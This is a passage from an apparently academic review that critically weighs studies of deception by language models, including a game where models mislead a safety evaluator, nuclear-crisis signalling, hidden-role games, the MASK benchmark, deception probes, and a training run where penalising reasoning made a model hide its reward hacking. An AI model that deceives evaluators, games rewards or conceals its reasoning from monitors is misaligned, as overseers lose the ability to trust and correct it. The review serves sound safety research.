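| Confess | 5 | 0 |
| Deceive | 15 | −10 |

All four models chose to deceive in every trial, whether or not their instructions told them to. Pham takes this as evidence that models have a strong tendency to scheme without prompting.

The payoffs provide a simpler explanation. If the evaluator approves a deceiver with probability *p*, deceiving earns 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 25*p* − 10, on average. Confessing never earns more than 5, so a model that maximizes its average points should deceive whenever it estimates the chance of approval at more than 60%. The threshold is lower if the evaluator might reject a confession. The instructions encourage the model to expect success by including the line that it "can manipulate the evaluator's perceptions", and they also give it a dishonest character.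 The deception is "without prompting" only in the sense that the instructions contain no order to deceive.

The success rates are ambiguous too. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won approval every time, but all three faced the same evaluator, Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3, the only model that sometimes failed, faced GPT-4o. As an evaluator, Llama 3.3 may have believed what the others told it, or it may have been inclined to approve any system that answered politely. Pham could distinguish these explanations by having it evaluate a system that gave plainly dangerous answers.

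The private plans are better evidence that the models were trying to mislead the evaluator, because the models wrote the plans before they spoke. Models' later accounts of themselves are less reliable. After the restaurant games in which it had instructions to lie, Claude 3.7 Sonnet always answered no when Pham asked whether it had tried to mislead the other player. Yet in the versions with earlier consultations, it answered yes at least 87% of the time when Pham asked whether it had thought of techniques to deceive Alex.

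### Signals in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, with assigned personalities, in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed its rival and predicted what the rival would do. It then announced an action, which Payne calls its signal, and chose the action to take, which could differ from the signal. The models saw only descriptions of the 30 possible actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score between −95 and 1,000 and recorded the difference between the scores of the signal and the chosen action.

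| Model | Action matched signal | Action more aggressive | Action less aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Payne calls the mismatch rates "deception rates". They depend partly on the scale, because an action counts as a match if its score is within 50 points of the signal's. The mildest actions are only a few points apart, while the most extreme are 50 to 150 points apart. If a leader announced a formal protest (3 points) and then sent forces across the border (50 points), her action would count as a match. If she announced a threat against cities (850 points) and then took the next step up, a final nuclear warning (950 points), it would count as a mismatch.

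This affects one of Payne's main claims, that Claude built trust when little was at stake and abused it later. Claude matched its signals in 84% of its low-level actions but exceeded them in 70% of mid-level and 60% of high-level ones. Part of this contrast may come from the uneven scale, and part may come from grouping turns by the action Claude took, since a player's most aggressive actions are the most likely to exceed what the player announced.

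Payne also quotes Claude as acknowledging the strategy. In the quoted passage, however, Claude says that it is escalating above the action it predicted from its opponent, and does not mention its own signal. Claude had been instructed to compare its action with its prediction, so the statement is not an admission of deception.

A more basic question is whether the signals could have deceived anyone. In one part of the appendix, Payne describes them as a way for the leaders to communicate within a turn, before they see each other's actions. In another, Payne says that neither leader saw the other's signal until the following turn, when a summary listed it beside the sender's actual action. If the second description is right, the rival learned of the signal and the action at the same time, so a false signal could not mislead the rival about that action and could affect only the sender's reputation.

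### Did GPT-5.2 set a trap?

Payne's most dramatic example is a crisis between GPT-5.2 and Gemini that had a deadline at turn 20. GPT had often announced more aggressive actions than it took. On turn 18, for instance, it announced a nuclear threat and launched a conventional attack. On turn 19 the game recorded an all-out nuclear strike, which Payne describes as GPT exploiting its reputation to strike when its opponent least expected it.

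GPT's last signal was true. It announced a campaign of limited nuclear strikes, which scored 725, and chose that action. A rule that simulated accidents then raised the action to 1,000, an all-out strike.

Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT's habit of not carrying out its threats, so GPT's earlier conduct did help to mislead it. To show that GPT had planned this, Payne would need evidence that GPT held back in earlier turns so that Gemini would underestimate it. The reasons GPT gave on turn 19 were about the deadline and the fact that "we are currently losing on the only victory metric". These reasons are consistent with simply choosing the best move each turn. Payne allows that the pattern may have emerged from the effect of the deadline.

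Gemini's response to one of its own accidents is better evidence of an intention to exploit a false belief. Only the leader who had an accident knew that it was one. Gemini wrote afterwards that it had probably "convinced Beta that I am more risk-prone than I actually am", and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. It had not caused the belief on purpose, so the accident was not deception under the traditional definition. But Gemini planned to profit from the belief when it could have told Beta the truth, and Chisholm and Feehan's broader definition would count this as deception.

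Payne's simulation is unusual in recording what each player expected of the other. Rivals rated Gemini's signals "not credible" in 21% of assessments, against 8% for Claude's and 9% for GPT's, so they seem to have noticed that Gemini was less consistent. These records could show whether a signal changed a rival's prediction, but only if the rival saw the signal before predicting.

### The studies compared

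The table lists Pham's two games separately because they support different labels.

| Study | Messages possible? | Model chose its own message? | Plan on record? | Measure of receivers' beliefs? | Label the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | No | No message to choose | Reasons for each move | No | Silent defection |
| Taylor and Bergen | Yes | Yes | The action itself, chosen before the message | No | Lies and misleading proposals, often meant to influence the opponent |
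| Pham, restaurant advice | Yes | Yes | Yes, before and during the conversation | No, only Alex's choice | Selfish advice, and deception where Maya hid the commission |
| Pham, safety evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes, before and during the conversation | No, only the evaluator's decision | Intended deception in an assigned role |
| Payne | Yes, but perhaps too late to affect the rival's action | Yes | Private reasons, given with the action | Yes, predictions and credibility ratings | Mismatched signals, with some plans to exploit a false belief |

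## Does a lie count when the game or the prompt calls for it?

Several of the experiments that found deception in models either asked for it or used games in which players expect it. Pham told some models to lie, for example, and Cicero played Diplomacy. Critics often say that such lies do not count. They may mean that the lies misled nobody, that telling them was not morally wrong, or that they do not predict how the model would behave elsewhere. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. A poker bluff, for instance, can mislead an opponent without being morally wrong.

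### What a poker bluff shows

Suppose Maria holds worthless cards and bets 100 into a pot of 100. Her opponent, Tom, can beat her only if she is bluffing, and he knows that she is bluffing in one in four bets like this. If he called, he would win 200 a quarter of the time and lose 100 the rest of the time, for an average loss of 25, so he rightly folds.

Maria has deceived him, because she bet to make him think she probably has a strong hand, and he now thinks so. Like the male firefly that expects some predators, he knows how often such signals are false but not which ones are.

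But she has not wronged him. Tom sat down to a game in which players bluff, and he hoped to bluff too. He consented to bluffs about her cards and not much else. If she lied that his car was being towed, so that he would leave the table and she could look at his hand, he would have good reason to complain.

The bluff is also poor evidence about how Maria treats her friends, because honest people bluff at poker too.

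### Is an expected falsehood a lie?

A bet is not a statement, so it cannot be a lie. But players also talk, and Maria might say that she has a flush when she doesn't. Albert Carr would not have called this lying. In "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", a 1968 article in the Harvard Business Review, he endorsed the view that a falsehood stops being a falsehood when everyone understands that nobody expects the truth. He thought this applied to business as well as poker. In a passage collected in Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he says that nobody expects poker players to follow "the ethical principles preached in churches".

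Thomas Carson reached a similar conclusion about bluffing for a different reason. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), he imagines telling a buyer that $90,000 is the lowest price he will accept for his house, when he would take $80,000. Dictionaries would call this a lie because it is a deliberate false statement meant to deceive, but Carson thinks a liar must also guarantee the truth of what she says. In ordinary conversation we do this automatically, which is why "it's true that the sky is blue" means the same as "the sky is blue". People do not normally guarantee their claims about their lowest price when haggling, so Carson concludes that such bluffs are rarely lies.

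On this account, lying depends on the speaker's guarantee, not on what listeners expect. In a variation on Carson's example of the frightened witness, a camera recorded the crime, so the witness knows that the jury will not believe him. His false testimony is still a lie because he is under oath. A guilty defendant who pleads not guilty seems different, because nobody treats a plea as a guarantee. TOW Project's *Bluffing* lists such pleas among the bluffs that people generally accept.

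Carson holds that misstating your bargaining position is usually permissible if you have good reason to think the other side is doing the same, and usually wrong if you don't. He does not think a bluff is acceptable just because it is not a lie. A bluff can still be deceptive, since *Bluffing and Deception* (Carson, 2015) defines deception without mentioning a guarantee of truth. The custom of bluffing covers the price a seller would accept, but not the condition of the roof.

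Carson applies the same reasoning to the board game Risk, where he thinks false statements about a player's intentions are not lies. He admits that most people have no strong intuition about this and says such cases should not be used to test a definition.

A social dilemma is harder to classify than Risk or a courtroom. If Maria promises her friends that she will order the cheap dish, they will take it as a guarantee. Players in an experiment may know only that their messages are cheap talk, but that does not give them permission to lie. Two colleagues choosing a restaurant also use cheap talk, and one who deliberately named the wrong place would be lying. Experimenters could remove the doubt by telling players whether false announcements are an accepted part of the game.

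### Games that leave little room for honesty

In a hidden-role game, some players must conceal their role to win. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models on a version of the party game Secret Hitler. Each model read a transcript of the first five rounds, in which it was the Fascist Leader and would win if the others elected it president. In the sixth round, two opponents asked which party it belonged to, and one added that she would treat silence as a confession. Every model falsely claimed to be a Liberal at least once.

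The models did not choose this role, and they had almost no chance of winning honestly, since three of the other four players wanted to keep the Fascist Leader out of office. The prompt began by telling them to play "RUTHLESSLY TO WIN". The game has a law against lying in speeches, but the prompt calls it a formality, so it does not restore the guarantee that Carson requires. The false claims misled nobody, because the researchers had written the other players' lines in advance.

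The result therefore shows that models will state a known falsehood when told to win a game that depends on lying. The "at least once" threshold is also easy to meet. A model that lied 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The exceptions may be more informative. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. In a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet announced that it was a Liar.

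In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied a game in which players did have other players to deceive. They ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, each with four to eight copies of Llama 3.2. The program randomly made some of them impostors and the rest crewmates. Impostors win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number, while crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. Before each vote, the survivors discuss whom to suspect. An impostor can win without saying anything false, but it has to hide its role.

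Milkowski and Weninger report that 91.2% of deceptive statements were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and 2.2% were outright falsehoods. They conclude that the models preferred ambiguity to lying. But their published coding scheme has labels only for falsification, concealment, equivocation and unusable text, with none for honest statements, and they applied it to crewmates as well as impostors. About 98% of the players' statements were suggestions or requests, such as a proposal to check a room. A classifier with no honest option might well have labeled these as equivocation.

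The low rate of falsehoods suggests that assigning a model a deceptive role does not make it lie constantly. No type of deception predicted who won. Equivocation increased with the number of players voted out. The researchers attribute this to social pressure, but games with more votes also have more discussions, and so more statements of every kind.

### Games in which a player can choose honesty

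*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets models choose their own roles. At the start of each mission, five players secretly decide whether to be cooperators, who try to complete it, or defectors, who try to sabotage it without being caught. They play cards, discuss the results and can accuse a suspect. Cooperators score by helping the mission and identifying defectors. Defectors score by playing sabotage cards, with a bonus if they play enough of them and escape accusation. Olson and colleagues chose point values that made either role potentially worth choosing, so a model could win honestly.

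The experiment covered 12 models in more than 1,000 games. The rules stayed the same, but the story varied across ten themes, including a fantasy quest, an insurance company and a police force. The table shows how often four of the models chose to cooperate.

| Model | Fantasy | Insurance | Parenting | Policing | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
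| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 95% | 75% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 100% | 19% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 23% | 22% | 22% | 20% |

Olson and colleagues chose realistic themes because of what game scholars call the "magic circle", a space in which players suspend normal social rules. If models behave differently inside it, their conduct in a fantasy game is a poor guide to their conduct at work. Qwen2.5 fits this concern, since it was far more likely to defect on a quest than in an office. Gemma 3 27B usually cooperated on the quest but defected as a parent or a police officer. Testing only one theme would have been misleading about either model. Gemini's choices varied much less across themes, which makes them better evidence of a general tendency, at least within this game.

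Choosing to be a defector is a move that the rules offer and the other players know about, so it is not yet deception. Any deception comes later, in the discussions. Olson and colleagues say that all the models were willing to "outright lie", but their classification of successful deceptive speech gives this claim little support. Outright falsehoods made up 0% of such speech for 10 of the 12 models, and 1% and 9% for the other two. Most of the rest was subtler influence or blame-shifting, in which a defector responds to an accusation by accusing somebody else. Some of the speech classified as blame-shifting was presumably lying, since defectors know everyone's role and can tell when an accusation is false.

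*So Long Sucker* is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Nobody has a secret role, but a player must eventually betray her allies to win. An online report of the same name describes 162 games that four models played in January 2026. The models could write private notes, and in 107 cases these contradicted what they told the other players. One model told Yellow "let's work together!" while planning to eliminate Yellow with Blue and then betray Blue.

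These notes are good evidence of insincerity, but the game did not necessarily require it. A reader of the report pointed out that a player could offer an ally a deal that openly included some chance of betrayal. If the player then betrayed the ally, that would be defection without deception.

Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour gives this some support. In games against other models, it repeatedly offered to keep their chips safe in an "alliance bank", then declared the bank closed and kept them. In 16 games among four copies of Gemini, no copy mentioned the bank. The copies arranged to take turns instead, and each won about a quarter of the time, so a player could win without this particular scam.

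The report concludes that Gemini exploits weak opponents and cooperates with equals. That disposition would be worrying, because a model that had it might behave well with capable evaluators and badly with ordinary users. But four copies of one model are also likely to produce the same proposal and accept it, regardless of how they rate one another's abilities. Pairing Gemini with a different model that played equally well would help distinguish between these explanations.

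### When the prompt supplies the character

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, varied a model's character directly. Copies of Gemma 3 12B played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with messages, under one of three personas:

- **benevolent:** cares about the opponent's payoff as much as its own, and does not wish to deceive
- **neutral:** tries to maximise its own payoff
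- **deceptive:** cares more about its own payoff, and "may consider how to mislead or deceive" if this serves its interest

Gemma broke 84% of its promises to cooperate when given a deceptive persona, 1.1% with a neutral persona and none with a benevolent one. Because the rate varied with the persona, none of these figures can be treated as the rate at which Gemma lies in general.

The neutral players defected but rarely lied about it. One wrote that it was defecting this round and hoped both players could cooperate afterwards. The goal of a high payoff was therefore not enough to make this model deceptive, but a sentence about deception in the prompt was enough.

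Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the deceptive persona as instructed to mislead, but the sentence in its prompt only permitted misleading, and only when it benefited the player. On average it did not benefit the player. Against a neutral opponent, a deceptive player scored 1.69 points per round, while a neutral player scored 2.33. The deceptive players may have misjudged their interests. They may also have read the sentence as a description of the character they were supposed to play.

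In the second game, four players shared a supply of apples that would run out unless enough of them stopped harvesting to clean up pollution. Deception went with much higher earnings in this game. A deceptive player among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 per round while they earned 1.38, compared with 3.76 and 2.14 when nobody could send messages. But deceptive players promised to clean in only 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, compared with promising cooperation in 89% of their defections in the prisoner's dilemma. The games differ in other ways, but a player that lied only for gain should have lied more in the game where lying seemed to raise earnings.

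It is also unclear how many of these promises anyone believed. Every player could see who had harvested in earlier rounds. The benevolent players may have kept cleaning because the apples would otherwise disappear, not because they trusted the deceiver.

### Is the model only playing a part?

*Mask or Mind?*, by Berger and Dung, compares several versions of the view that language models play characters, much as an actor plays Hamlet without wanting to kill anyone. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues discussed a model told to sell cars for more than they were worth. On their view, the model simulates a dishonest salesman who intends to cheat the customer, but it has no intentions of its own because its behaviour is "role play all the way down".

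According to another version of the view, models play roles in some situations and act on their own beliefs and goals in others. Berger and Dung find this version in the work of Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who describe a model given the role of a secret service agent with a reason to deceive the president. The model called the user "Mr. President", which suggests that it was writing fiction because it thought the user wanted fiction.

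Role-play may explain why a model said something false, but someone can still believe it. The car buyer overpays whether he is dealing with a dishonest agent or a simulation of one. Theatre audiences know they are watching a play and poker players know their opponents bluff, but the buyer has not agreed to be misled. Shanahan and colleagues accept this point, and warn that a model playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a real person under threat.

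Berger and Dung think the difference still matters for judging risk. A model that joins in an obvious fiction is unlikely to fool its user, who can usually stop it by clarifying the request. A simulated character may also be replaced by another that has no reason to continue the deception. A model with lasting goals of its own would be more likely to keep deceiving as long as deception served those goals. It might also deceive by playing a part, such as pretending to be harmless, and that would count as real deception by the model.

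Berger and Dung suggest telling the two apart by testing whether a model's deception depends more on what it stands to gain or on cues about its character. By that test, some of the results above look like role-play. Gemma 3 27B's cooperation rate in LieCraft ranged from 12% to 100% as the story changed under the same rules. The deceptive persona made more false promises in the game where deception earned it less.

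But neither result is decisive. A model with values of its own might also care more about some of LieCraft's fictional victims than others. Berger and Dung point out that the role-play view can be made to fit almost any result, because an honest answer can be explained as the model playing an honest character. They want supporters of the view to say in advance which part a model is playing and what would make it stop. If a model played the same part in every situation, that would be hard to distinguish from having that character.

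### When the prompt asks only for a good result

Most experiments with social dilemmas use a milder instruction, such as Shi and colleagues' instruction to maximise the outcome. It does not mention deception.

In a single round of the Diner's Dilemma, a player who follows this instruction should order the expensive dish. Her order is therefore evidence that she obeys the instruction, not that she would be selfish without it. But the instruction does not require her to promise the cheap dish, and a false promise should gain her nothing from companions who follow the same instruction. So the instruction explains GPT-5.2's expensive orders better than it explains the model's false promises.

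Gemma's neutral persona had much the same aim and broke only 1.1% of its promises, while GPT-5.2 acted against nearly all of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. The two studies used different models and games, and Shi and colleagues required an announcement every round, so the comparison does not show how much the instruction mattered. A better test would run one game with three prompts: one that asks for the best outcome, one that asks for the best outcome without misleading anyone, and one that sets no goal. If false promises were common only under the first prompt, the model would seem to treat the goal as permission to lie. If they were just as common with no goal, the instruction could not be the cause.

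Lies told under this milder instruction are more worrying than lies told under an order to win ruthlessly, because people give real agents instructions like the milder one. Someone who asks an agent to sell her house for as much as possible has not asked it to invent a rival bidder, and the buyer has not agreed to play a game that allows such lies.

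## What evidence could show that a model meant to mislead?

If an agent tells a house buyer about an imaginary rival bidder, the words alone don't show whether it invented the bidder to raise the price or produced a sentence that sellers often use.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception by a model, but do not yet have them. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. The label is therefore a claim about a model's beliefs and goals, which nobody can observe directly.

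We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a good idea of what it wants. If a hungry dog walks past a bowl of food, it probably hasn't noticed the food. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. A chatbot may also do nothing except talk, so if it asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, we have no other behavior to show which statement it believes.

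Social dilemma games help provide this evidence because players act as well as talk, and the points give them a goal, even if an experimenter assigned it. When GPT-5.2 promised to order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, as it had planned, its order showed that it was prepared to act on the plan rather than the promise, but not why it had made the promise.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

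A model can seem to deceive strategically when it is only acting out of habit. Smith and colleagues borrow levels of deception from biology and reserve the word "strategic" for the highest, where the deceiver acts because of the effect on another's mind. In one of their borderline cases, other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, which a second copy of the model then approved or rejected. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they say further investigation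 is needed to be sure.

A model may also promise to cooperate regardless of what it plans to do. People often promise to do their part before a shared task, and the model may be repeating a pattern that is common in its training text.

The model may also be playing a role or following an instruction. In one test, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted to fool the user would have left out the explanation. Gemma seems to have been trying to refuse while still giving a letter.

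Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it identified itself as Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it identified itself as Gemini again as soon as they said it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was false but not a lie. Claude may likewise have believed Shi and colleagues when they told it, falsely, that it had announced a catch of no fish, and it supplied a motive for the announcement.

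### Do models believe the test?

Smith and colleagues examined MASK, a benchmark that puts a model in situations that give it a reason to lie and checks whether it contradicts what it knows or has been told. They showed several Google models the prompts that set up these situations and asked whether they would be likely to see each one in real use. For comparison, they included prompts software developers had written for real products. Every model except Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than the real ones.

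A yes-or-no question about realism might itself make a model more likely to judge a prompt unrealistic, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the most likely job of each prompt's author. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom for real ones.

This shows that the models can recognise an artificial situation when asked about it. It doesn't show that they had noticed before they were asked, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. A useful next step would be to compare how often a model lies in situations it finds plausible and in those it doesn't. If the rates were similar, disbelief could not explain much of the lying.

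A model's disbelief in the scenario is also less of a problem in a game between two models than in MASK. In one MASK prompt, a fictional US president questions the model, so a false answer misleads nobody. The dinner in the Diner's Dilemma is fictional too, but the other diners are real players that read the announcements before choosing. A model could be quite sure that it was in an experiment and still try to mislead them.

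MASK can also miss deception, because it checks one statement at a time. In one example, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents in the building. The assistant admits that they do, but invents the reassuring detail that the rodents stay in areas completely separate from the sanctuary. MASK counts the answer as honest because it tests only whether the model lied about what the staff knew. An experiment that compares only announced and actual orders would miss the same kind of deception. For example, Maria could truthfully announce that she will order the expensive dish, but falsely add that her doctor told her to eat lobster.

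### How far should the scepticism go?

MASK is designed to compare models, not to label single answers, and Smith and colleagues accept that mistaken labels do less damage to a comparison. This defence works best if the mistakes affect all the models about equally. They may not, since Gemma found the situations believable and the Gemini models mostly didn't.

Another reply is that researchers can leave intentions aside and look for statements the model believes to be false. Strategic deception often involves such statements, and they are easier to produce in an experiment. Smith and colleagues answer that this approach has the same problems, because a model can produce a falsehood by reflex or as fiction, and a prompt can change what it takes to be true.

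This answer is weaker for games in which a player chooses before it speaks. If the prompt shows that a player has already chosen to defect, and it replies "I have chosen to cooperate", there is little doubt that it had reason to believe its reply was false. But even if the player knew the reply was false, that doesn't show it meant to mislead, because a speaker can lie without needing to be believed, as Carson's frightened witness did.

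Smith and colleagues largely accept that imperfect evidence is better than none. They think that a detector with "any signal at all" would have uses, and that one trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. But they object that nobody could check whether it worked on them without trustworthy examples. This is a strong objection to announcing that a particular model intends to deceive, but it matters much less if the detector is only used to choose which of ten thousand transcripts to read first.

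### Written plans and reasoning

A plan that a model writes before it speaks can establish that an announcement was insincere, but rarely why. If the model writes "I will order the expensive dish" and then promises to order the cheap one, the plan shows only a mismatch. If it writes "I will promise the cheap dish so that the others order it too", the plan also gives the purpose. Such statements of purpose are among the best evidence available, and Smith and colleagues accept that a clear statement of deceptive intent is usually enough to label the behavior deception.

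A plan's value as evidence depends on how the experimenter asks for it. Shi's prompt invited the scouts to plan some secrecy, and in *When Agents Lie* the players saw their plans again before they acted. Tirapongprasert and colleagues avoided both problems. Before the first round, they asked each player only what strategy it intended to follow, and told it that neither player would see the written answer again. However, a strategy written before a 30-round game is weak evidence of whether the player meant a promise it made in round 20.

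A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working out an answer, has a further advantage over a plan written on request, because the model may need that reasoning to reach its answer. Smith and colleagues report that models in 2025 had trouble with complicated schemes unless they could write out their thoughts, and that the most sophisticated deception the researchers knew of appeared in such text. But a false promise in a two-action game is simple enough that a model may be able to make one without writing anything about it.

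Silence in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and training can make it weaker. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

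| | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions that suggest hacking | up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of hacks the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model kept taking shortcuts but wrote about them less. In a comparable run without a penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and a shortcut is not a lie to another player. But if training punished a model for writing "I will mislead her" before making a false promise, the model might similarly stop writing the sentence and keep making false promises.

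Models also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew the model had this ability when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet. The more control a model has, the less we can trust its reasoning as an unguarded record.

If researchers label examples by the reasoning alone, they will count a deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down. A detector trained on those labels may then learn to recognise talk about deception, which any reader could have spotted. It is more useful to edit the reasoning and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, if a player's reasoning includes the sentence "If I promise, she will cooperate", an experimenter can delete it, or replace it with "She has already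 chosen", and let the model continue. If the model no longer makes the promise, the sentence probably helped lead to it. If the model still makes the promise, it may have written the sentence to explain something it was going to do anyway.

### What did the receiver believe?

Whatever a sender intended, it has deceived nobody unless someone ends up with a false belief. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose a measure of this called belief misalignment. They describe the truth as a list of facts φ, each true (1) or false (0), and the listener's beliefs as a list *b* of numbers for the same facts. If the speaker sends *n* messages, the measure is

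misalignment = (‖φ − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖φ − *b*₀‖) / *n*

where *b*₀ and *b*ₙ are the listener's beliefs before the first message and after the last, and ‖ ‖ adds up the gaps between belief and truth. A positive number means that the conversation moved the listener away from the truth.

Suppose Maria will order the expensive dish, so the statement "Maria will order the cheap dish" is false. Her companion initially thinks the statement is 50% likely to be true.

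| Maria's message | Companion's belief afterwards | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| A false promise, believed | 80% | 0.3 |
| A false promise, ignored | 50% | 0 |
| An honest warning | 10% | −0.4 |
| A sincere promise she later abandons | 80% | 0.3 |

The measure correctly distinguishes a lie that works from one that everybody ignores, like most of GPT-5.2's promises in the Diner's Dilemma. But it gives a lie and a change of mind the same score, because it does not depend on what Maria planned.

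The researchers tested eight models in four kinds of conversation: showing a house to a buyer, giving nutrition advice, asking for a donation and bargaining over items. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures, such as the number of false statements. So people's judgements of deception seem to depend quite heavily on whether the listener ends up misled.

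When not told to deceive, the models scored 0.41 on average, on a scale that the researchers had adjusted to run from 0 to 1. The original formula can give negative numbers, so the meaning of 0.41 depends on the adjustment. If they rescaled the whole range evenly, 0.5 would mean no change in the listener's beliefs and 0.41 would mean a slight improvement. Comparing models' scores is safer than interpreting 0.41 on its own. The abstract's figure of deception in about 26% of turns appears to come from a different measure, in which a language model judged whether each message was deceptive. The averages for that measure in the four tasks are 36%, 12%, 17% and 40%, and their mean is 26%.

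Training models to follow instructions had opposite effects in different tasks. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.20 when selling a house before this training and 0.67 after it, but its score for nutrition advice fell from 0.52 to 0.33. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as a sign that models use deception as a strategy when it is useful. But the trained model may simply praise the house more persuasively, without considering what the buyer will wrongly conclude.

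They then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to keep belief misalignment low. Its misalignment score on house sales was 0.11, 78% below that of the standard instruction-trained version, but its task score also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. The result is useful whatever caused the false beliefs, but we can't tell from it whether the training removed an intention or a habit. Another language model estimated the listener's beliefs, so the trained seller may partly have learned what leads that model to give favorable estimates.

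In a game between models, an experimenter can measure the receiver's beliefs more directly by copying the receiver mid-game. One copy reads the sender's promise, and another reads an admission that the sender will defect. The experimenter asks each copy how likely the sender is to cooperate, while the original continues the game undisturbed. Sobel's definition requires this comparison. Asking a copy of the sender what it expects the receiver to believe would provide some evidence of the sender's intention, as Sutter's similar question to human senders did.

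### What do deception probes detect?

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. To build a probe for truth, they might feed the model "China is bigger than the Vatican", label its activations "true", and repeat this with many other true and false sentences. The probe receives only the activations, so if it can sort new sentences correctly, the activations must contain information related to truth. A deception probe works the same way, with examples labelled honest and deceptive.

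A probe may have learned something other than what the labels were meant to capture. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) point out that a probe for truth might instead track whether a claim is widely believed. They mention an early probe that failed on sentences with a negation, although later ones have done better. They also doubt that probes can distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A climber may treat every rope as frayed until she checks it, without believing that it is. What someone accepts changes with the stakes, while a belief should change only with the evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers have to watch how a system behaves in many situations to tell the two apart. The distinction matters for a model in an assigned role, which may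 accept for the length of a game that it is a blogger in Honolulu without believing it.

Deception may also have no single internal pattern for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any internal representation of "discovered attack". Likewise, a model's deceptions could be recognisable without sharing an internal pattern.

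Tirapongprasert and colleagues report what looks like a much stronger result. In their prisoner's dilemma, the program reversed each player's chosen action 10% of the time, so a recorded defection could be an accident. They took rounds in which a player with the deceptive persona had promised to cooperate but was recorded as defecting. They then used different kinds of evidence to try to tell whether the player had chosen to defect or its choice to cooperate had been reversed.

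| Evidence | Score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 1.00 |
| Facts in the prompt, such as past moves and persona | 0.76 |
| Words in the message | 0.65 |
| Words in the private reasoning | 0.50 |

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen example of one kind is ranked above a randomly chosen example of the other. The researchers conclude that the model represents "deceptive intent" internally even though its reasoning does not reveal it.

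The probe separated the two groups perfectly, but it found an intention to defect, not an intention to mislead. The activations were recorded as the model was stating its action, so the probe only needed to detect whether the model was choosing "Defect" or "Cooperate". It would presumably give the same result for a player who defected after openly saying it would.

The result for the private reasoning is also weak. Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidents, so the uncertainty range is wide (0.36 to 0.65). The test counted words and pairs of words, so a person reading the same text might notice an intention that it missed.

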